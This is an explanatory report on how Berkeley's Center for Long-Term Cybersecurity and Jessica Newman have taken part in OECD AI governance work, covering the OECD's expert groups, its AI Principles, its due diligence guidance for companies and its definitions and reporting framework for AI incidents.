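# The Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's work with the OECD and other international AI governance forums

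## How outside experts take part in the OECD's AI work

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a research centre founded in 2015 in the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. Since 2019 it has run the AI Security Initiative, which studies how to anticipate, measure and manage the risks of AI and writes guidance for developers, users and policymakers. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*, UC Berkeley allotted a tenth of the director's time to working with AI policy, standards and governance bodies. Jessica Newman, a policy researcher who earlier published as Jessica Cussins Newman, led the initiative before Nada Madkour. By August 2026 Madkour's title was director, according to Madkour's own profile, *Nada Madkour*. In February 2026 Newman, Madkour and four co-authors published a 67-page CLTC standards profile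 for AI agents, as PPC Land reported in *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies that sets policy standards, many of them non-binding. In May 2019 its member countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a month later the G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from them, according to the OECD. The standard consists of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Under the principles as the OECD (2022) listed them, before a 2024 update, AI should serve well-being and inclusive, sustainable growth; be fair and centred on human values; be open and explainable; be safe, secure and robust; and have someone accountable for it. The recommendations cover matters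 such as labour transition and international co-operation. To help countries put the principles and recommendations into practice, the OECD opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) on 27 February 2020. According to *A platform to share and shape AI policies*, an OECD leaflet about the launch, the site's database of national AI policies was a joint project with the European Commission. The database now covers almost 70 countries.

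### Where the expert groups sit

Outside specialists helped develop the Principles before any government adopted them. In 2018 the OECD committee then responsible for digital policy formed an informal expert group, with people from business, civil society and other groups, to work out what such principles might contain. In July 2019 the committee agreed to create a standing Network of Experts (ONE AI). The network first met in early 2020, and the committee has renewed its mandate every year since. This history and most of the rules described below come from the network's terms of reference for participants, dated 17 July 2024 (OECD, 2024).

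Official authority lies elsewhere. At the top is the OECD Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission. Below it, the Digital Policy Committee (DPC, until 2024 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy) brings together national delegates on digital questions. Below that is the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which the committee created in early 2022 by promoting one of the informal expert groups to an official body. AIGO is the channel through which the remaining expert groups feed into the OECD's work programme. (In documents from 2018 and 2019 the same abbreviation refers to the original expert group, a trap for anyone tracing the history.)

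The expert groups are advisory. The OECD states that they are not official OECD bodies, are not governed by the rules for such bodies and cannot issue guidance on its behalf. Their participants do not represent the OECD. The groups change as the work changes. In 2022 there were two, one on classification and risk and one on tools and accountability, alongside a task force on computing power. By June 2024 there were six, covering data and privacy, an AI index, risk and accountability, AI futures, AI incidents, and computing and climate.

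### From nomination to published paper

Experts join a group by nomination or direct invitation. Delegates to the DPC, AIGO and other OECD bodies can nominate experts, and each member country may nominate two per group as members. Four stakeholder bodies can also nominate experts: Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee. The Secretariat, the OECD's staff, receives nominations by email and passes them to the group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite each person. The co-chairs and the Secretariat can also approach people directly, for specialised knowledge or to correct an imbalance in the group. In *Catelijne Muller joins OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Incidents*, a notice from the Dutch organisation ALLAI, Muller spoke of being "invited to join" the group, for example. Universities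 have no nominating body of their own, so an academic needs the backing of a government or one of the four stakeholder bodies, or a direct invitation.

An expert's place in a group lasts one year and can be renewed. At the end of each year, the co-chairs weigh the expert's interest, attendance and contributions against the expertise the group will need next. Participation is usually tied to a job, and an expert who changes jobs has to tell both the Secretariat and the nominating body, which then decide whether the expert stays. Experts also agree to use their own judgement, regardless of the interests of the institution that employs or nominated them. Formally, then, a CLTC researcher takes part in an OECD group as an individual, and CLTC's published positions are not a guide to what that researcher argued in meetings.

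The work is light and unpaid. Groups meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, or roughly ten to thirteen hours a year, and exchange documents between meetings by email and on a shared platform. The OECD asks experts for a minimum of roughly 2.5 hours a month, counting one 90-minute meeting and an hour of preparatory calls; co-chairs give three to five hours. The AI Futures group began with 54 experts, and if all of them had attended a 90-minute meeting and shared the time equally, each would have had less than two minutes to speak. Most of an expert's detailed influence must therefore come through agenda suggestions and written comments on drafts.

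Those drafts come from the Secretariat, whose staff prepare the agenda with the co-chairs, keep a record of each meeting and write the reports. The reports should accurately reflect the group's discussions and decisions. Once a comment period closes, the group reopens a question only if it agrees that new information justifies doing so. Co-chairs aim for full consensus, which means that nobody objects to a deliverable or recommendation in the group's last meetings or through its official channels. Failing that, they can accept rough consensus, where only a minority disagrees and "a broad majority of participants (at least 50% plus 1) agrees". That threshold is lower than "broad" suggests, since 28 people in a group of 54 would be enough, even with 26 opposed. If the group doesn't reach even rough consensus, the Secretariat may still draw on the discussion for a report, provided that it describes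 the disagreement neutrally.

The Secretariat then presents the draft to AIGO, where government delegates review it, and to the DPC, the parent committee, which is responsible for approving it. The terms of reference provide for presentation to the two bodies "as appropriate" but do not set out approval as a separate step. An expert group cannot adopt anything itself. A sentence that the experts agreed on can be removed during government review, and delegates can ask for one that no expert proposed.

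### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) combined with the OECD's AI programme at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, two weeks before the date on the terms of reference. GPAI was an initiative that governments began in 2020, with its own experts and a secretariat hosted at the OECD. The plan, set out in a concept note, was for a single partnership of all OECD and GPAI countries on an equal footing.

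Under that plan, as GPAI (2024) described it, ONE AI and GPAI's expert group would merge into one community of experts nominated by member countries or invited by the Secretariat.

The process for producing documents also changes. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes it to a Steering Group and then to the Plenary, where all member countries sit, and then writes the full text in consultation with the experts. The Plenary can then approve and declassify the document, which is published with both the GPAI and OECD logos. Expert groups gain representation because their co-chairs sit on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers. Experts may also develop projects outside the official programme of work. Member countries have three weeks to comment on these proposals, and the projects carry a separate, affiliated brand. A text connected to GPAI therefore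 may not have been approved by governments.

The concept note and the terms of reference are not fully consistent. GPAI envisaged no time limits on experts' participation, while the OECD's terms appoint each expert for one year at a time. The two are compatible if "no time limits" means no cap on renewals. The terms also still send drafts to AIGO and the DPC and do not mention the Plenary's power of approval. The OECD was still offering the July 2024 terms to participants in March 2026, so they remain the best guide to how an expert group works from day to day. The concept note is the better guide to what happens to a GPAI document afterwards.

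The merged partnership has grown since. It has 46 member countries plus the European Union and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. After ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) listed key projects, including analysis of AI agents and a policy toolkit for non-member countries. The list, which covered only priorities, did not include AI incidents or corporate due diligence, the subjects closest to Newman's OECD work.

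### Newman's place in the groups

In January 2026, the OECD's *Jessica Cussins* page, which uses Newman's earlier name, listed her as a "ONE AI Observer" from academia with places in two expert groups. One, the Expert Group on AI Incidents, advises OECD countries as they define, monitor and report events in which AI causes harm or plausibly could, according to the OECD's *Incidents Experts* page. The other, the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, compares leading risk management frameworks and looks for ways to make them work together. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, it also worked on due diligence guidance for companies, which the OECD has since published.

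The biography on Newman's page is out of date. It describes her as a research fellow at CLTC who also works for the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, two AI non-profits. *Jessica Newman*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists her roles at both non-profits as past. The CNAS biography mentions only the Risk and Accountability group, and it is also partly out of date, because it gives Newman the director's title that Madkour now holds. The OECD does label people who have left. For example, it marks a participant from the Partnership on AI, who belonged to the same two groups, as a "Former ONE AI participant". Newman's page had no such label in January 2026, which supports her membership of both groups but doesn't show when she joined each one, who nominated or invited her, or how often she attended.

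The OECD expects both members and observers of these groups to take an active part. It states that there is no substantive difference between them in practice, except that members may get priority when space at an in-person meeting is short. The rule for rough consensus refers to "participants", a term that covers both, so an observer's objection should weigh as much as a member's. In the GPAI Plenary, however, observers can speak but have no part in decisions.

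Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, became one of three co-chairs of the OECD's AI Futures group in 2023. The OECD (2023) identified him as director of the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a separate centre at the university. He has no connection with CLTC's programme, so his work in the group is not evidence of CLTC's influence.

### What the confidentiality rule hides

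Participants may not release material they receive through a group unless its source authorises them to, and they should not use or disclose the group's discussions and documents for purposes outside the group's work. The Secretariat records the meetings, but only its staff have access to the recordings. It sends participants a summary and may publish a version of it, without attributing views to individuals unless they agree. The OECD encourages experts to promote the group's work in public, as long as they make clear that they do not speak for the organisation.

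The OECD published a summary of the AI Futures group's first meeting, held on 13 July 2023, with a list of participants that included Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. According to the summary, some experts valued open-source AI as a counterweight to proprietary control, while others feared misuse and accidents. The group also split over whether to start with policy recommendations or with the values behind them. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it, so the summary leaves out who took which side.

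The gap is wider for Newman because what matters most is what happened to particular comments. Without the drafts and the comments on them, an outsider cannot tell whether she proposed a given phrase, supported someone else's or objected to it unsuccessfully. It is still worth comparing an OECD report with an earlier CLTC paper that resembles it, but the resemblance could equally come from another expert, a government delegate or a source that both texts drew on.

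## From AI principles to company practice

### Newman's case for the Principles

The week after the OECD launched the AI Principles in May 2019, Newman, then a research fellow at CLTC, defended them in *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, an opinion article for the Washington newspaper The Hill. She gave three reasons not to skip over the Principles, though she wrote that readers might be tempted to see them as one more non-binding text with little effect.

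One was the breadth of agreement. All 36 OECD members at the time had signed on, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, for a total of 42 countries. They included the United States, at a time when many governments were wary of international agreements. Newman saw this as a strong answer to talk of an "AI cold war". But the answer was incomplete because China had not signed on.

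Newman also valued the emphasis on human rights and democratic values. She found American support for it notable because, until February 2019, the Trump administration had concentrated on the economic and security sides of AI. Her last reason was the scope of the OECD's ten short items, which ran from inclusive growth to safety, while many national AI strategies dealt mainly with research and development. AI systems had to respect existing law at a minimum, and governments would keep assessing the systems' effects, since risks can emerge unexpectedly.

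Newman herself raised the obvious objection that people were tired of new AI principles. Her best reply was that if even a few of the most powerful OECD countries backed the Principles with national policies, they might have enough influence over the multinational companies leading AI development to set a global standard. On this view, the Principles matter to the extent that governments act on them, which can be checked.

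Some of the early action produced more principles. Many countries drafted national AI ethics frameworks, according to an OECD review covered in ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*, while Canada and the European Union proposed comprehensive regulation. Binding rules came later, and not everywhere. The OECD's 2026 tables of AI rules and frameworks around the world include the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and a 2024 Council of Europe convention, but Canada's entry is still a voluntary code. The American entry, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, is also voluntary. That weakens Newman's argument, which relied on policy in the most powerful countries.

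The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest trace of its text in these later documents. The OECD says that the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, NIST's framework and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations each adopt the definition, refer to it or depart from it only slightly. Newman's prediction that NIST would draw on the OECD's work was correct to that extent. But a shared definition helps to settle only which systems a rule covers, not what the rule requires. The EU also had its own ethics guidelines by 2019 and might well have legislated without the OECD.

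### "Decision Points in AI Governance"

In May 2020, a year after the article, CLTC published Newman's study *Decision Points in AI Governance*, on how organisations were turning principles into practice. This account relies on press coverage by VentureBeat, a technology news site, and on Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds* (2020), which both quote interviews with her.

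Newman divided AI governance since 2016 into three stages. Companies and governments first released about 85 sets of principles. A consensus then formed around themes such as privacy, human control, explainability and fairness. From 2019 the work shifted to putting the principles into practice, and Newman expected those who had adopted them to come under pressure to follow them. She thought early efforts would be especially influential, because organisations, technologies and regulations tend to lock in early choices.

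Newman's three cases were Microsoft, OpenAI and the OECD. At Microsoft she studied AETHER, an internal ethics committee with seven working groups, which helped shape company policy on defence contracts and on the use of facial recognition in a US prison. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt or a betrayal of peer review, but Newman credited the company with encouraging developers to think about the ethics of releasing a model.

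The OECD case covers how the G20 came to endorse principles identical to the OECD's. According to VentureBeat, Newman concluded that the G20 would not have done so without the leadership of Japan, which hosted the 2019 summit. The endorsement mattered because China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD. Newman's sources included OECD staff, who were well placed to know what happened but had an interest in their text's success. Her claim about Japan is plausible but hard to test, because VentureBeat did not describe the negotiations.

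Newman also argued that OECD.AI could counter "AI nationalism", in which countries see AI as a race and accept lower standards to get ahead. She told Global Government Forum that intense competition could encourage some countries to cut corners on safety and accountability, and that the resulting distrust could contribute to the use of AI as a weapon. OECD.AI could help because governments wanted evidence, metrics and case studies for their own decisions, which the site was well placed to provide.

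This supports only a modest version of the claim. The site can help governments that want to regulate well learn from others, but it does little to change the incentives of those that expect to gain by moving faster. Newman herself expected countries with different political and economic systems to keep applying the same principles differently.

In the short term, she hoped governments would build on the principles in their AI strategies and in how they bought, tested and monitored their own AI systems. In the medium term, she wanted international standards and best practices that governments could adopt more easily. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability set out to provide something close to this. In the long term, she hoped for robust regulation, including international law against unacceptable uses.

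### A common process for managing risk

The group started from the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, published on 23 February 2023, which divides risk management into four parts. An organisation defines the scope and context of an AI system, including the people involved at each stage of its life. It assesses how likely and serious the possible harms are, for individuals and for society, given that small risks can add up to a large one. It treats the risks by preventing, reducing or ending them. It also governs the whole process, which for the OECD includes building a culture of risk management, monitoring results, keeping records and consulting people.

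The group cannot take sole credit for that report. A separate body, described on the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability* page, completed its mandate in early 2023, around when the report appeared.

An early OECD page on the Risk and Accountability group sets out a five-step plan. The group would map existing standards onto the four-part process, compare their terms and look for gaps, turn the results into good practice on due diligence, study certification schemes, and develop an online tool for comparing frameworks. The group's three co-chairs at the time came from IKEA, the German engineering association VDE, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank.

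The OECD published the comparison in 2023 as *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*. It found that all the frameworks analysed follow a similar process, sometimes with functionally equivalent steps. The aim was to promote interoperability, so that companies could count work done under one framework towards another and reduce their compliance costs. The table below shows roughly how the terms correspond, with the steps of the OECD's 2026 guidance for companies in the last column.

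| Four-part process | NIST's term | Closest steps in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | 2 (identify and assess harm) |
| Assess | Measure | 2 (identify and assess harm) |
| Treat | Manage | 3 (stop, prevent and reduce harm) and 6 (remedy) |
| Govern | Govern | 1 (policies), 4 (tracking) and 5 (communication) |

The frameworks agree less about what counts as a risk. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while NIST includes opportunities as well as threats, as the OECD notes in a glossary. The OECD's own guidelines for multinational companies cover harm to people, society and the environment, including harm linked to a company only through its suppliers or customers. A company could therefore follow another framework's process faithfully and still overlook how the workers who labelled its training data were treated.

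### One hiring tool, six steps

The OECD (2026) turned this work into its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Its digital policy committee (DPC) and its Investment Committee, which oversees work on responsible business conduct, approved the text on 26 January 2026. The OECD published it on 19 February, according to *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The guidance is voluntary, but the OECD expects National Contact Points to use it in their decisions. These offices, run by governments that support the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, promote those guidelines and handle complaints about alleged violations.

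The guidance covers suppliers of data, computing power and finance, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. A retailer that buys software to sort job applicants' CVs, for example, is a user, and the OECD lists CV sorting among the uses that leading frameworks identify as potentially high-risk.

The retailer begins with its own policies (step 1). With workers and unions participating, it adopts a policy that commits it to the AI Principles, and it makes senior managers and the board responsible for due diligence. It sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk. It can also screen vendors before buying and put its expectations into their contracts.

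Next the retailer identifies and assesses possible harm (step 2). It lists all its uses of AI and decides which ones need a closer look. The CV software clearly does, because biased data can lead to discriminatory hiring, as the OECD warns elsewhere. The British government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* also lists digital exclusion and discriminatory job advertising as risks. The retailer asks the vendor which risks it has found, how it ranked them and what it is doing about them. If the answers are inadequate, the retailer can consult academic studies or reports from campaign groups while it continues to press the vendor.

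The retailer then ranks the risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how reversible it is. The retailer also has to work out its part in the harm, because that determines its duties. If it rejects qualified applicants because of a biased score, it is probably causing or contributing to the harm. If the vendor mistreated the people who labelled the training data, the retailer is more likely to be only "directly linked" to that harm, and its main duty is to put pressure on the vendor.

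If the retailer finds that the software marks down older applicants, it should stop using the software in that way and plan how to prevent a repeat (step 3). The OECD suggests that users run independent tests where technically feasible and consider disclosing when AI has informed a decision. The retailer can agree a deadline for corrections with the vendor and make future orders conditional on those corrections. Ending the contract is normally a last resort. The suggestions specifically for users focus on the workforce, with measures such as grievance procedures and talks with unions. Job applicants are not employees and seldom have representatives, so the retailer has to work out what it owes them from general provisions on consulting the people affected.

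The retailer then tracks whether the corrections work (step 4) by monitoring the software in conditions like those of actual use and checking that the vendor has made the promised changes. It publishes its policies, the significant risks it found and its reasons for prioritizing some over others (step 5), although it may withhold commercially confidential information. If the software has damaged applicants' rights, the retailer should also inform those applicants directly, in a timely and accessible way.

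The last step, remedy (step 6), aims to put people in the position they would have been in without the harm. A rejected applicant might get a fresh review, but if the job has already gone to someone else, the only options left may be compensation for lost earnings or an apology. Companies that caused or contributed to the harm have a duty to provide a remedy, while those only directly linked to it should press their business partners to provide one.

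Remedy is also where the guidance adds most to existing frameworks. The OECD lists related provisions from 18 frameworks for step 1 but from only seven for step 6, which covers remedy. Neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's framework is among the seven.

### Who should choose the risks?

After all six steps, the retailer still has no list of biases to test for and no rule for deciding how large a gap between older and younger applicants is too large. The OECD left these out deliberately, because it describes its approach as "risk-agnostic" and expects each company to identify its own priorities.

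OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, had campaigned for two years for a stronger text. It was disappointed that the final version "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI", and criticised it for not mentioning repressive governments as users of AI. It still found the guidance useful, particularly for applying all six steps to AI and for stressing engagement with the people affected.

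The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), one of the stakeholder bodies that can nominate experts to OECD groups, was harsher. Its *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC objected that the text doesn't mention the risks AI poses to workers or acknowledge that employers have used AI to undermine freedom of association.

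Part of this criticism goes too far, since two of the OECD's hypothetical cases do concern workers. In one, a company uses AI to monitor warehouse staff and then dismisses people it believes are organising a union. In the other, data workers' mental health suffers from reviewing graphic images. But the cases explain the difference between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, and do not give employers the guidance on surveillance or discrimination that the unions had wanted.

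There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to companies. The guidance has to serve chip makers, banks and retailers, whose risks have little in common. The OECD also wanted the text to stay "evergreen" as understanding of AI risks changes. Freshfields points out that a framework built around process can apply in different jurisdictions. A fixed list might also encourage companies to check only what is on it.

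These arguments work better for new or unusual uses of AI than for hiring, where governments have already described the main dangers. A company that chooses its own priorities may prefer the risks that are cheapest to address. The OECD expects companies to show that their ranking is credible, but because the guidance is voluntary, outsiders may have little chance to challenge the ranking before someone complains. The OECD could have kept the core text general and put detailed risks in a regularly updated annex. It seems to be moving in that direction. OECD Watch expects online models that apply the guidance to particular risks and users. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP), announced an online tool for mid-2026 that the OECD would update as research became available.

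The OECD's foreword thanks OECD Watch and TUAC for their feedback, but both were disappointed with the outcome. Contributing to an OECD text does not mean agreeing with the final version or having changed it, and this applies to Newman too.

### Newman's taxonomy

Newman had taken a more detailed approach in *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, a CLTC paper in circulation by January 2023. Claude Baudoin, a consultant who co-chairs an AI task force at the standards consortium Object Management Group, summarised the paper in a reply to a Cloud Security Alliance forum post, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness* (Roza, 2023).

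According to Baudoin, the taxonomy combines seven stages in the life of an AI system with eight characteristics of trustworthiness, such as safety, fairness and privacy. Newman assigned a total of 150 properties to the 56 resulting combinations. Some combinations have a single property and one has 26. The stages and characteristics follow NIST's framework.

The OECD's guidance helps the retailer decide who is responsible, how to deal with the vendor and what to do for people it has harmed. The taxonomy is more useful for examining the software itself, because the retailer could look up fairness at the deployment stage and find specific properties to check. That would fill part of the gap the critics identified, although the taxonomy lists desirable properties rather than harms. Its detail also makes the paper long. Baudoin thought the paper important but warned that its 78 pages were "not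 for the faint of heart", and a small company might never finish it.

Nothing in the guidance connects it to the taxonomy. The OECD lists 41 references for it, including work from outside bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but nothing by Newman or CLTC. The foreword credits the Risk and Accountability group as a whole, with its "over 100 representatives", and names no individual member. The taxonomy and *Advancing accountability in AI* both follow a system from planning and design through to operation and monitoring, but they came out within weeks of each other and both drew on NIST's framework, which is enough to explain the similarity.

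## Defining and reporting AI incidents

The Expert Group on AI Incidents, the other OECD group Newman belongs to, deals with harm that has already happened or nearly did, whereas the due diligence guidance is for companies looking for harm before it happens. The group's job is to give countries a common way to record these events, so that a failure in one place can serve as a warning elsewhere.

Countries can pool their reports only if they count the same things. If one country records every malfunction of a driverless car and another records only those that injure someone, the first will look more dangerous merely because it counts more events. In *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, the OECD's Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) found that older industries use the word "incident" in incompatible ways. In aviation, an incident is a safety problem that falls short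 of an accident. The international scale for nuclear events uses the word up to level 3 and "accident" from level 4. European law on medical devices counts any malfunction, and even inadequate information from the manufacturer, as an incident.

The OECD wanted to settle its terms early. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) says that aligning national schemes after countries had built them would be costly and inefficient.

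### From the 2022 workshops to the 2024 definitions

An earlier expert group, on classification and risk, began working on incidents in 2020. In March 2022 the OECD consulted companies and universities in Singapore, and in July and August it held two informal workshops on a "strawman", a rough definition meant to invite criticism. The European Commission, NIST and the non-profit AI Incident Database took part.

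Some participants in these consultations wanted the definition to cover violations of human rights, while others warned that such harm is hard to demonstrate. Participants agreed that near misses were worth recording, but feared that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering them. In November 2022 the Secretariat presented a working definition to AIGO, the working party of government delegates. The definition covered events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. One working version also included the word "allegedly" in brackets, which would have extended the definition to unproven claims.

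The OECD set up the Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023. Staff reviewed more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and the group discussed drafts of the definitions at six meetings. The Digital Policy Committee approved the resulting policy paper for publication on 14 March 2024, and the OECD published it that May. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) still labels each definition a draft, and no country has to use them.

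The definitions rest on four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the four harms |
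| Serious AI incident | An incident that kills someone or causes a serious form of one of the harms; disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope alone |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

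The four categories of harm are broad. Financial loss and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property, while damage to a person's reputation falls under human rights. Election interference counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that classify elections as infrastructure, and as harm to communities in other countries. Harm from deliberate misuse is also an AI incident, even if the software worked as its makers intended. For example, the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used AI-generated images to pose as Brad Pitt.

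The 2022 drafts distinguished near misses from hazards. A driverless car on sale with a known defect was a hazard, and the same car running through a junction without hitting anyone was a near miss. The 2024 definitions treat both as hazards, which is simpler but no longer separates an ongoing danger from an event in which someone escaped harm by luck.

The clearest outside source for the OECD's wording is the draft EU AI Act. Perset and Aranda acknowledge that they built on its definition of a serious incident, and the OECD's list of harms closely follows the Act's. In the EU text, any infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights makes an incident serious, whereas the OECD requires the breach itself to be serious. This difference matters for pooling reports. The OECD also lets each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so two countries could adopt its definitions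 in full and still produce totals that should not be added together.

### A shirt, a camera and a fine

A British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. The AI Incident Database records the case, and Sean McGregor and Kathrin Grosse cite it in *When it comes to AI incidents*, an August 2025 OECD blog post that gives their own views. The classification below is this report's, not theirs or the OECD's.

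The event is an AI incident if the fine caused harm. If the recipient paid, the loss counts as harm to property. If officials cancelled the fine before it was paid, the case is weaker, but the recipient may still have suffered stress, and the definition sets no minimum for harm to health. The episode might also have breached the recipient's legal rights, but a headline is not enough to establish that.

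The wrongful fine was not a serious incident, because nobody died and a single fine is not serious harm to property. It was not a disaster either, since a disaster must also be a serious incident. If the same fault had produced thousands of wrongful fines, they might together have been a serious incident, because the definition covers a "series of events" as well as a single one.

If an official had noticed the shirt and never sent the fine, the misreading would have been a near miss, and so a hazard. If armed police relied on the same software to decide which cars to stop, a misreading could plausibly get someone killed, which would make it a serious hazard. The software makes the same mistake in each case, but the label depends on how people use the output and whether anyone checks it.

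### What the acknowledgements show about Newman

The 2023 stocktaking paper thanks "Jessica Cussins" of CLTC, among others associated with the incidents group, for oral contributions, so she was involved by October 2023, when the OECD's digital policy committee approved the paper. There is no sign that she or CLTC was involved at the start of the process. The OECD does not list Berkeley among the organisations for the Singapore consultation or the workshops of July and August 2022.

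The 2024 definitions paper lists "Jessica Cussins (UC Berkeley)" among 43 people thanked for oral and written contributions. She is not among the eight experts and eight national delegates it separately credits with "invaluable feedback and suggestions". Perset and Aranda led the drafting, after initial research and drafting by Kevin Paeth of the UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation.

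The acknowledgements of the 2025 reporting framework list 44 delegates and experts, but not Newman or anyone else from Berkeley. The word "including" introduces the list, so it may be incomplete, and she may still have taken part. There is better evidence that she was involved in the definitions, but it shows only that she contributed, because the group's confidentiality rule covers the comments.

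### Twenty-nine questions, seven of them compulsory

The 2025 framework turns the definitions into a reporting form. It took a different route to publication than the definitions did. AIGO discussed it, but GPAI, which had by then merged with the OECD's AI programme, approved it on 13 December 2024.

OECD staff began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's own scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its incidents monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The table shows the resulting 29 criteria.

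| Group | Compulsory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; any unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet (3) | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; related AI Principles |
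| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; highest level of autonomy |
| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

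The person who received the camera fine could complete the compulsory part of the form in a few minutes. They would give the report a title, describe what happened, identify themselves as an affected person and attach the notice. They would choose "incident" for severity and "economic/property" for type of harm. The question about the system's role is harder. The misreading was a direct cause, but if an official approved the fine without looking at the photograph, "overreliance" also applies, and the form allows both answers.

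Keeping the compulsory part short makes sense for a form that anyone may use, since a member of the public will seldom know what data a company used to train its model. But the date, country, product and company are also optional. Regulators could not easily tell whether two reports without these details described the same event, or whether one product was failing in several countries. Perset and colleagues allow an authority that adopts the form to make more questions compulsory, but if each authority chooses different ones, the reports become harder to combine.

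The framework covers only incident reporting. It gives developers and regulators no guidance on preventing or responding to incidents, and it doesn't change national reporting laws.

### What a monitor built on news reports misses

While the experts worked on definitions, the OECD built the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to collect real cases from news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. (Another OECD post gives much larger figures, with 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day.) An AI system then picks out the incidents and sorts them by country, industry, severity and type of harm.

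The monitor was partly meant as a "reality check" on the definitions. Because it relies on news reports, it doesn't depend on companies to disclose their own incidents, but it also has the weaknesses of news coverage. The OECD chose "reputable" outlets with the help of the Alexa traffic rank, which measured a website's traffic rather than its accuracy. News stories also often report unproven allegations, although the final definition of an incident dropped the bracketed "allegedly".

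The larger problem is that newspapers do not cover every incident. A wrongful fine caused by a misread shirt makes a good story, but a council that quietly cancels a hundred fines from ordinary misreadings will attract no coverage. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page states that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of the total. It also describes an exponential increase in incidents, but some of that growth could reflect greater interest among journalists, and data from the monitor alone cannot distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in coverage.

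The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rises for some, falls for some, and fluctuates for others. A theme's share can fall without the problem shrinking, because a surge of stories about deepfakes, for example, would lower the share of every other theme.

The OECD planned to reduce these gaps by letting people submit reports directly, using the 2025 form. It also expected to add court judgments and regulators' decisions. These sources would help with cases that someone is willing to report or litigate, but a failure that a company keeps to itself would stay hidden unless a law required the company to disclose it.

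### The security objection

McGregor and Grosse support the framework but argue that it leaves out information that security teams need when someone deliberately exploits a weakness in an AI system. Those teams have to decide whether to publicise the weakness. If attackers already know about it, a public warning helps everyone else protect themselves. If few people know, security teams usually keep it quiet until the maker has fixed it. To decide, they need to know how easy the attack is, how widely the method has spread and whether other products share the faulty component.

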